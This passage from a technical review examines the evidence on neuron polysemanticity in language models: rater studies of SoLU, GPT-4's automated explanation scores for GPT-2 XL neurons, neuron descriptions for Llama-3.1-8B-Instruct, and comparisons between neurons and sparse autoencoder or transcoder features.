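The control result is similarly uncertain. Its share differed from each of the other two by 12 or 13 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points on each difference, so the extra normalization could account for none of SoLU's benefit or nearly all of it.

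### Disagreement between raters

One rater found about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40%. All three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. If they divided the 300 ordinary neurons equally, the difference between 20% and 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due only to which neurons each person happened to see.

After the team revealed which neurons came from which model, the raters discussed the difference in their ratings and attributed it to one rater's stricter standard, especially on small activations. For example, a neuron might fire strongly on legal terms and weakly on scattered other words. Only a lenient rater would ignore the weak activations and accept the neuron.

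This could also explain why the raters disagreed only about ordinary models. SoLU shrinks weak activations towards zero, so a SoLU neuron's snippets would have fewer pale highlights for a strict rater to object to. If so, the size of SoLU's benefit depends on how strict the rater is. SoLU tripled the share of neurons the strict rater found interpretable and raised it by half for the others. Elhage and colleagues say the effect might be larger under a stricter definition, but they are reluctant to conclude much from one person's ratings.

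For a prevalence estimate, the disagreement between raters matters more than the sampling error. The 35% is roughly the average of one rater at 20% and two at 40%, and three other raters could have produced a figure anywhere in that range or outside it. Rating thousands more neurons would reduce the 5-point margin of error but not the 20-point difference between raters.

### What strong firings reveal about the rest

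Elhage and colleagues later cautioned that top examples show only how a neuron behaves when it fires strongly. This limitation applies especially to models designed to make strong activations monosemantic, and Elhage and colleagues now think the measure is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues instead rated examples from the full range of activations.

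The caveat weakens the 60% figure more than the 35% figure. SoLU acts directly on the difference between strong and weak activations, so it could improve the ratings without making neurons any more consistent overall. Nothing in an ordinary model's design favours neurons that look consistent only at their strongest activations.

A rule based on some of a neuron's strong activations may not fit others. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neuron to Graph*, using a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they took the 20 top-activating texts and used ten to build a rule automatically. Their program trimmed each text to the shortest passage that kept at least half of the activation, identified the tokens that mattered, and tried likely substitutes for them. It then used the resulting patterns to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten texts,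 counting it as firing only when its activation exceeded half of its maximum.

The average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The rules consist of particular tokens, so they would work well for a neuron that fires on one word and badly for one that fires on any phrase about music. Foote and colleagues found that neurons in later layers tend to respond to more abstract concepts, which probably explains much of the fall. A low score therefore does not mean that a neuron is polysemantic, and the scores are not shares of interpretable neurons.

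The SoLU study also gives an example of a neuron whose strongest firings included three unrelated triggers: a Dutch phrase, variations on the English phrase "a fun, over the top", and a Swedish phrase. SoLU therefore does not reliably give neurons a single meaning, even when they fire most strongly.

### Features that SoLU may hide

The extra layer normalization complicates the 60% figure further. When a concept is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes all of their activations small, but the normalization enlarges them before they reach the next part of the network. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets the model keep concepts in superposition, barely visible in the activations the raters saw. They suggest that some concepts in SoLU models have their own neuron and dominate whenever they are present, while others are spread across many neurons and have a large effect only when no concept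 of the first kind is active.

To test this, they looked at examples from a range of activation levels, before and after the normalization. Neurons that had seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after the normalization, particularly at low activations. One author then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body, and found the same pattern. The author knew which examples came from before the normalization and which came from after, and the team calls the experiment informal, but they thought the effect was too striking to be the result of bias.

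The performance results also fit this explanation. Models did worse when SoLU suppressed distributed concepts and recovered when the normalization could restore them. But the team had originally added the normalization to fix problems with the scale of activations and make training easier, and those benefits may also have contributed to the recovery. They describe the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

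Layer normalization cancels any overall rescaling of its input, so dividing by the softmax's denominator has no effect on what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model using x × exp(x) in place of SoLU would behave identically. Its neurons would have different activations, however, and potentially different top examples, which is another reason for caution.

Ranking texts by SoLU activation favours those on which a neuron fires almost alone. For example, a layer of four neurons might receive inputs of (4, 4, 4, 4) on one text and (3, 0, 0, 0) on another. Under SoLU, the first neuron's activation is 1 on the first text and about 2.6 on the second, so the second text ranks higher. Under x × exp(x), the activations are about 218 and 60, and the order reverses. A neuron's meaning may well be clearest on texts where it fires almost alone, so some of the 25-point improvement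 could come from a change in which examples the raters saw. Nobody rated the neurons on texts ranked by x × exp(x), so the size of this effect is unknown.

Hidden concepts would matter less if they were rare or unimportant. The ratings do not show whether the concepts that get their own neurons are the most common or important ones, a question raised in the study's online summary. Elhage and colleagues believed that many of the hidden concepts are essential to the model's performance and may be harder to study than those in an ordinary model. They still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many neurons they could not understand before.

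*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) conjectures that SoLU also reduces the effective capacity of hidden layers, or how much they can represent. The paper connected layers from GeLU and SoLU models to each other and found differences that ordinary performance tests do not easily reveal. If the conjecture is right, the hidden concepts may not include everything an ordinary layer would have represented.

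### Stronger forms of sparsity

SoLU encourages only a few neurons to have large activations but does not force the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues later tried a stricter constraint, allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this result using a model with a single neuron.

Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token, and that a neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and gives each of the other three tokens a one-in-three chance when it is off. The average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training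 favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

More recent results are more encouraging, at least for small models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so later normalization has no small activations to enlarge.

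The researchers had a language model describe each of 100 random neurons from its top examples, then use the description to predict whether the neuron fired in 20 new examples. Average accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 67% for one with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each. With a sample of only 20, the true share could be as low as about 83%, which is still far above the 35% for ordinary models and the 60% for SoLU.

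This is consistent with the single-neuron example, in which the neuron has two meanings because there are too few neurons for the four features. A very wide layer trained on simple stories may have enough neurons for most of the concepts it needs. The accuracy test also gives more weight to strong activations, because the researchers chose firing examples in proportion to activation strength.

It is unclear how far any of this extends to large models. Barez and colleagues see SoLU's hidden concepts as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one layer's activations, for example by setting most weights to zero. They report that such models have more monosemantic neurons but take much more computation to train and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The largest model in the SoLU study had about 50 billion parameters.

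## Automated explanation scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Human raters can judge a few hundred neurons, as in the SoLU study, but a large language model has hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was about 0.15, and fewer than 1% of neurons reached 0.8. A low score means GPT-4 did not find a description that predicts the neuron's activations well, which can happen for many reasons besides polysemanticity.

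### How the method works

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 then received the five excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with a number next to each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

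In the second step, GPT-4 simulated the neuron. It received the description and new excerpts, without the real activations, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for each token. The researchers averaged the possible values, weighting each by the probability GPT-4 gave it, so equal chances of 6 and 8 would count as 7.

The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens:

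r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the real activation of a token, p is the predicted one, and a bar denotes an average. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to boats and half as strongly to soup, and GPT-4 describes it as a neuron for boats. On a five-token text, the activations might be:

| | The | ferry | serves | soup | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
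| Predicted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 3 and 2. The products of the deviations add up to 70, and the squared deviations add up to 80 in each row, so the score is 70/80, or 0.875. The neuron has two unrelated triggers, and a description that leaves one out still scores above 0.8. If soup activated the neuron as strongly as ferries do, the score would fall to 0.61. But GPT-4 might then describe both triggers, as "boats and soup", which could score close to 1. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic.

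A more direct test is to replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that this took too much compute to do routinely. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

### Scoring on top and random text

The score depends on which excerpts the simulator sees. Random excerpts represent ordinary text, but most neurons fire too rarely for a small random sample to be useful. If a neuron fires on 0.01% of tokens, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only a 3% chance of containing a firing. The team therefore also calculated a "top-and-random" score from five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. These scores are generally higher than random-only scores, and this section reports them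 unless stated otherwise.

Adding top excerpts makes the test more lenient towards broad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it correctly predicts the firing in every top excerpt. It fails only where "stop" appears in other contexts, which five random excerpts will seldom include. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) warns that the method penalises missed firings more than falsely predicted ones. Bills and colleagues had already noticed that the descriptions were too broad.

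Part of a top-and-random score can also come from recognising which excerpts are the top ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a rule that predicts 1 for every token in a neuron's five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else. On a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which was not told which excerpts were the top ones, but it shows that an average of 0.16 is possible without identifying which words in them matter.

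GPT-4's descriptions contain information about the neurons. Chen gave them to a different simulator, a commercial model called Jev, which averaged 0.197 with the correct descriptions and 0.017 when each neuron had another neuron's description. Jev's 0.197 is also higher than GPT-4's 0.160 on the same neurons and descriptions.

### Scores across the network

OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, or at least 0.33% of the total. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700, or 0.6%. The two counts are compatible because OpenAI gave only a lower bound.

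Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to about 0.71 roughly triples the number of well-explained neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The method doesn't establish either cut-off as the right one for deciding whether a neuron is interpretable.

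Explanation scores are lower in deeper layers, and most of the thousand best-explained neurons are in early layers. Scores are also much lower when the model being explained is larger. OpenAI describes most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write descriptions for comparison, and OpenAI reports that these were better than GPT-4's. At least some of the low scores therefore reflect GPT-4's limitations rather than the neurons.

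### What a low score can mean

A neuron in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows how much the score depends on the description. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five descriptions of the neuron from examples where it fired most strongly. One description was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. With only the low-scoring description, the neuron would have looked almost inexplicable, even though it follows a simple rule.

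OpenAI adds that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description, and that some neurons may represent concepts unfamiliar to people, like the "alien features" mentioned earlier. Some neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to what is likely to come next instead of the current word. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, mention one that fires when the next token is likely to be "from". The highlighted words in its top examples could look unrelated to an explainer that did not check what followed them.

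The simulator can also fail to apply a correct description. Atkinson and Feucht note that simulation improves with larger models but had not reached human performance. Even a simulator that recognized the concept perfectly could miss a perfect score, because neurons fire more strongly on some instances than on others. For example, if a neuron fires rarely, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, a simulator that predicts 10 whenever the neuron fires and 0 otherwise would score about 0.87.

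Polysemanticity also lowers scores, but under the 1/√n estimate used earlier for image models, a neuron would need about 44 unrelated triggers for its score to fall to 0.15. GPT-4 could also have raised the score by mentioning more than one trigger in its explanation.

One experiment suggests that the low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. They started with random directions, then repeatedly had GPT-4 describe each one and adjusted it to better match the activations simulated from that description. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 can explain some patterns in this layer well, but the search was designed to raise the score and may have favoured patterns that are unusually easy to describe.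 The gap does not show how many of the neurons are polysemantic.

### An audit of the best-explained neurons

Huang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions were accurate, using a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed incorrect or ambiguous ones.

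On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test phrases that fit its description (a precision of 0.64), and half of the test phrases that activated it fit the description (a recall of 0.50). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

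The low recall is the more relevant result for counting polysemantic neurons, because a second meaning would appear as firings that the description does not cover. But Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, so some of the unexplained firings may have been very weak. Others may belong to the described concept, if GPT-4 defined it too narrowly. Recall also depends on how many test sentences came from each of the two procedures, so the recall of 0.50 does not mean that half of a neuron's firings in ordinary text were unexplained.

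The precision figure is more worrying because the test counted any positive activation, however slight. Even so, 36% of the phrases that should have activated a neuron did not.

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's score was −0.1. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 0.11, so the true correlation could be zero. GPT-4's scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. The result suggests that a description scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82, but it doesn't show whether either is more reliable than one scoring 0.2.

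### Why ten excerpts miss most mistakes

Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the scoring excerpts will expose the mistake only if one of them contains "2001". If a share q of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is:

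1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

When q is 0.1%, the chance of finding the mistake is about 0.5%. A 50% chance would require almost 700 random excerpts. The five top excerpts offer little help because the method selects them for containing "2000".

Finding the mistake might not lower the score much either. Suppose the neuron fires equally strongly on one token in each of the five top excerpts, and the simulator predicts all five firings correctly but also wrongly predicts one on "2001". The correlation over the 640 tokens in the ten excerpts would still be 0.91.

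The random excerpts are also unlikely to reveal a second meaning that the explanation missed. If an unrelated trigger appears in 0.1% of excerpts and activates the neuron too weakly to reach the top examples, the random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time. A neuron like the "Schönhe" one could therefore have a high explanation score despite its many other triggers.

### Whether the described neurons affect the output

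Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. In one example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace a neuron's activation with the one it has when the text says 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should then answer 2001.

The researchers grouped neurons whose descriptions related to numbers, verbs, times or locations, and changed those with the highest explanation scores first. In most tasks, this had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen neurons. Using the descriptions related to numbers worked better than chance, but still far worse than choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

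This is a good reason not to rely on the descriptions when editing a model, but it is weak evidence about polysemanticity. GPT-2 XL may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, so a neuron that responds only to years could have almost no effect by itself. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a causal effect for each concept, so it would not count a neuron with no measurable effect as polysemantic.

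The wording of the descriptions also makes some of them hard to judge. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and many name a broad category followed by a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Two careful judges could disagree about whether a question mark fits that description, and so give the same neuron different precision.

### Changing the prompt and the explainer

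Lee and colleagues tested how much the format of the examples shown to GPT-4 affects the scores. The original prompt listed every token with its activation, which made the text hard to follow. Their simplest alternative showed the ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, and it used less than half as many tokens as the original prompt.

Lee and colleagues sampled the same number of neurons from every layer of GPT-2 XL. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the new prompt raised the average score for the same neurons by 30%, from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, the average was 0.121 with the old prompt and 0.124 with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4, the stronger explainer, was evidently less affected by the old prompt's awkward format. These averages are lower than OpenAI's partly because Lee and colleagues had to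 use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator, since GPT-4's public interface did not provide the probabilities that the method needs.

They also looked at neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. When GPT-4 described a sample of these again using the original prompt, the average score was 0.228. The drop is probably due in part to the weaker simulator and to the extra revision that OpenAI's descriptions had received. Some of these neurons may also have passed 0.35 by luck, in which case they would tend to score lower on a second test.

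van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found severe instability of this kind in features from sparse autoencoders. When they repeated the simulation test with a new random draw of activating examples, a feature's new score had almost no relation to its old one. They did not test neurons, so the instability may be smaller for GPT-2 XL, but it is a reason to doubt whether the same neurons would pass 0.8 a second time.

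Human judges were much more generous. Five of the researchers used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate descriptions of neurons from the group above 0.35, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. GPT-4's descriptions averaged about 4.4 with either prompt. The raters only judged whether a description fit a display of the neuron's activations, whereas the simulator had to predict the activation on every token, so a description can look right to a person and still predict poorly.

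### Every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, extended the method to all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, so each received separate descriptions for the two directions. A language model trained for the task wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each direction, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. They also trained a small simulator to predict activations directly, which cut the cost to about five cents per neuron.

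To compare these descriptions with human ones, an expert on the team described 100 random neurons. The expert could try out descriptions on the simulator and revise them, but wrote an average of only three per neuron. Choi and colleagues then scored both sets on new text, first with their trained simulator and then with a larger Llama model that followed OpenAI's simulation method:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
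|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted, without extra training | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions scored higher than the human ones with both simulators, whereas OpenAI's contractors had outscored GPT-4. Having 25 attempts instead of three probably helped. The choice of simulator mattered much more than whether a human or a machine wrote the description. It changed the score of the same automated descriptions by 0.23, which is more than the average score in GPT-2 XL.

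The trained simulator may be better at understanding descriptions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned patterns that a person reading the description would not recognise. The score of 0.38 is therefore the fairer one to set beside OpenAI's 0.151, but even those two are not comparable, because the studies used different models, texts and mixes of excerpts. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, whereas OpenAI used five of each. Random excerpts lower the scores of overly broad descriptions, and they made up only a fifth of Choi and colleagues' excerpts. Choi and colleagues also chose the best of many descriptions. It would be a mistake to conclude from these scores that Llama's neurons are two or four times as interpretable as GPT-2 XL's.

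The pattern across layers also differs, with Llama's average score falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising. In several layers the scores form two clusters. The gap between them might suggest a cut-off between interpretable and uninterpretable neurons, but the lower cluster could contain neurons with one obscure meaning as well as neurons with several. Choi and colleagues do not report the share of neurons in either cluster.

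Users of the descriptions have also found "bible" neurons that fire on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues suggest that superposition may be the cause. Their scores would seldom reflect this, because they are computed mostly on the text that activates each neuron most strongly.

Transluce has since released newer models for explaining features, including a simulator that it last updated in December 2025. Other researchers have changed the form of the descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises choosing the best of several single descriptions and instead revises descriptions repeatedly using the neuron's real activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows a description to contain several concepts. Such changes could raise the scores of polysemantic neurons, so a higher average from a newer method would not mean that fewer neurons are polysemantic.

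## Neurons as the comparison group for sparse autoencoder features

Since 2023, many ratings of language model neurons have come from research on sparse autoencoders, which look for units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers also rate some neurons for comparison. Neurons usually score lower, but most studies report averages or rankings, which do not show what share of neurons are polysemantic. Only Anthropic's studies allow even a rough estimate of that share. In a one-layer model, a rater could make no sense of at least half of the neurons sampled, and the researchers wrote that neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet "typically" fired in several unrelated contexts.

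### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a small number of active parts. It approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation. Training reduces the error of the approximation while penalising a large sum of feature activations, so only a few features are active at each token. There can be far more features than neurons. If a network spreads each concept over several neurons, a single feature would ideally represent one whole concept.

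Bricken and colleagues applied this method to their model with 512 neurons and mostly studied a set of 4,096 features. One feature fires on Arabic script. Its direction has substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations correlate most with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They suggest that the model can safely combine languages in one neuron because a text is rarely in two languages at once. But one could also describe that neuron as responding to a single concept, "non-English text".

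### One rater and a 14-point scale

One author rated features and neurons without being told which were which. For each unit, he formed an interpretation and gave points for his confidence in it (up to 3), how well it fitted the activating tokens (up to 5), how well it fitted the tokens the unit made more likely (up to 3), and how specific it was (up to 3).

The SoLU study had relied on strong activations, so Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. The team considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above about 8.

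A median of 0 means that at least half of the sampled neurons scored 0. If about half of the 162 units were neurons, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so the share of the whole layer that would score 0 could be as low as 39%. One person did the scoring, and some neurons he could not interpret may have had a single meaning that he missed. At most half of the sampled neurons scored above 0, which is compatible with the 35% that raters found interpretable in ordinary models in the SoLU study, although the models and tests were different.

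Bricken and colleagues also had Anthropic's model Claude describe each unit and then use the description to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. Random guessing would score 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, but its median for neurons was 53%. An average above the median suggests that Claude scored much higher on a minority of neurons than on the rest. For example, it would average 58% if it answered perfectly for 16% of the neurons and guessed for the others.

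### Ratings from 0 to 100 in Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from more people, recruiting machine learning researchers interested in AI safety through an online chat group. The raters saw the tokens that activated a unit most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was removed, and some highlighted texts. They described the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. The units came from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and were either random or among the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task.

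| Units rated | Neurons, average | Features, average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Important for matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Important for classifying biographies by profession | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Important features were easier to interpret than random ones, but important neurons were about as hard as random neurons.

These averages do not show what share of neurons scored high. Random neurons would average 32.6 if they all scored about 33, but also if a third scored close to 100 and the rest scored 0. The share of rated neurons that scored 80 or higher could be anywhere from zero to 41%, since 41% of them scoring 80 would bring the average to about 33 even if the rest scored 0.

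A bigger problem is that few, if any, of these units were neurons in the stricter sense. Marks and colleagues use the word for any position in a list of activations, whether or not a non-linear function comes just before it. In a language model, the neurons in the stricter sense are inside blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, each of which ends with a linear step that mixes its neurons together. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of these blocks, the outputs of the attention layers and the hidden state, and compared the features with positions in the same activations. The low ratings of these positions are therefore weak evidence about neurons in the stricter sense.

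Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often described a unit by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. A unit that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural could therefore get a low rating despite having one clear meaning.

### Neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from small research models to a commercial one, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the hidden state halfway through the model, and compared the features with neurons from the MLP blocks before that point.

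Templeton and colleagues first inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons seemed much less interpretable than the features and were "typically activating in multiple unrelated contexts". This description is more direct evidence of polysemanticity than a low interpretability score, because it describes what the neurons responded to. If "typically" means more than half, at least 26 of the 50 neurons were polysemantic. With a margin of error of 14 points, the share among all the neurons they sampled from could be somewhat below half. They give no count, so the share can't be estimated more precisely.

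They then had a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random neurons and 100 random features and predict their activations on new text, much as in the simulation test for GPT-2 XL. The features scored significantly higher on average. They also did better when Opus rated how well a unit's description fitted each text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant throughout) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). Neither test measures what share of neurons are polysemantic. The second rates individual activations, so even the percentage of 3s would be a share of activations, not of neurons.

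Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they tested, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. This is good evidence that most features are different from neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron with one meaning can still be broader than a feature. For example, their smallest autoencoder had a San Francisco feature that split into eleven narrower features in the largest. If a neuron fired for all eleven, and they were equally rare and never occurred together, its correlation with each would be about 0.3 by the 1/√n estimate used earlier. Most people would still call it a San Francisco neuron. The effect would be smaller in the actual test, which used the smallest autoencoder and so had broader features.

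*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), by Chen, Cao and colleagues, finds a similar gap between features and neurons involved in recalling facts in Google's Gemma-2 models. Features scored about 0.6 on a version of the simulation test, roughly four times the neurons' average. The neurons were not a random sample, and the average again does not show what fraction of them are polysemantic.

### Whether the comparison is fair

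The researchers in these studies wanted to show that features were better than neurons, so blinding matters. The blinding may not have worked well in the one-layer study. On random text, the neurons' activations were above zero on 46% of tokens on average, compared with 12% for the features. As in the SoLU study, an experienced rater might have noticed the difference.

How often a unit fires also affects its automated score. Bricken and colleagues tested descriptions of units on a mixture of random text and text chosen because it activated the unit. When they reweighted the results to match ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. Features fire so rarely in ordinary text that even a few false predictions can outnumber the correct ones. The size of the gap between features and neurons therefore depends on the weighting, and neither weighting is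 obviously the right one.

Another reason to be careful with the automated scores is that a unit can outscore a neuron simply by being tied to one word. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model so that it no longer computed anything useful, then trained an autoencoder on its activations. The resulting features had a higher median score than those from the real model, because many of them fired on a single token such as "file", which is easy to describe and predict. The human rater and the test based on output tokens both favoured the real model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to larger models, with the result given in its title.

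Features are not perfectly monosemantic either. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when it is strongly active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* presents a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. If a neuron's weak activations were enough to classify it as polysemantic, many features would be polysemantic by the same standard.

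A fairer test would compare neurons and features that fire equally often. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, came close to this by keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons at each token and treating the rest as off. They compared these neurons with features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Like the Llama study by Choi and colleagues, they counted each neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. The test measured how well a unit's activating examples could be told apart from those of other units.

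In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as features on their top examples but noticeably worse on examples from the whole activation range. Much of the difference between neurons and features therefore seems to come from weaker activations. This fits the low scores in the one-layer study, where the rater saw the whole range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. With a large enough transcoder, 93% of the neurons in this layer had at least one feature with similar weights. But a feature typically fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so the 93% figure is not an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic. The feature may capture what the neuron responds to most strongly and leave out its other triggers.

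The model's small size may also contribute to the low ratings. Korznikov and colleagues ran their test of neuron descriptions on ordinary models and found an accuracy of 57% in the narrowest model and 67% in the one with layers 32 times as wide. The one-layer model had only 512 neurons, so its neurons may be harder to interpret than those in a wide model trained on similar text.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

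Researchers also prefer features because they give smaller circuits, which are the sets of connected units a model uses to perform a task. Marks and colleagues explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement with fewer than 100 features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this gap nearly disappears with a better choice of neurons and a better method of selecting them (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

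They used the same task. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to m, kept those with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains:

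faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, the faithfulness is 0.75. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should remove all the model's performance.

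In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's total, came close to a perfect result on both tests. A circuit of features needed about as many units. Part of the improvement came from using neurons in the stricter sense, taken before the MLP block's final linear step. Circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of positions in the block's output, the kind Marks and colleagues had used. The rest came from a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution.

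This is strong evidence that neurons can be useful for tracing circuits, but it doesn't show that they are monosemantic, because that depends on what each neuron does across all inputs. The size of a circuit depends on how many neurons matter for one task. For example, a neuron that fires on both plural subjects and Korean text could work very well in the agreement circuit, because none of the test sentences are in Korean.

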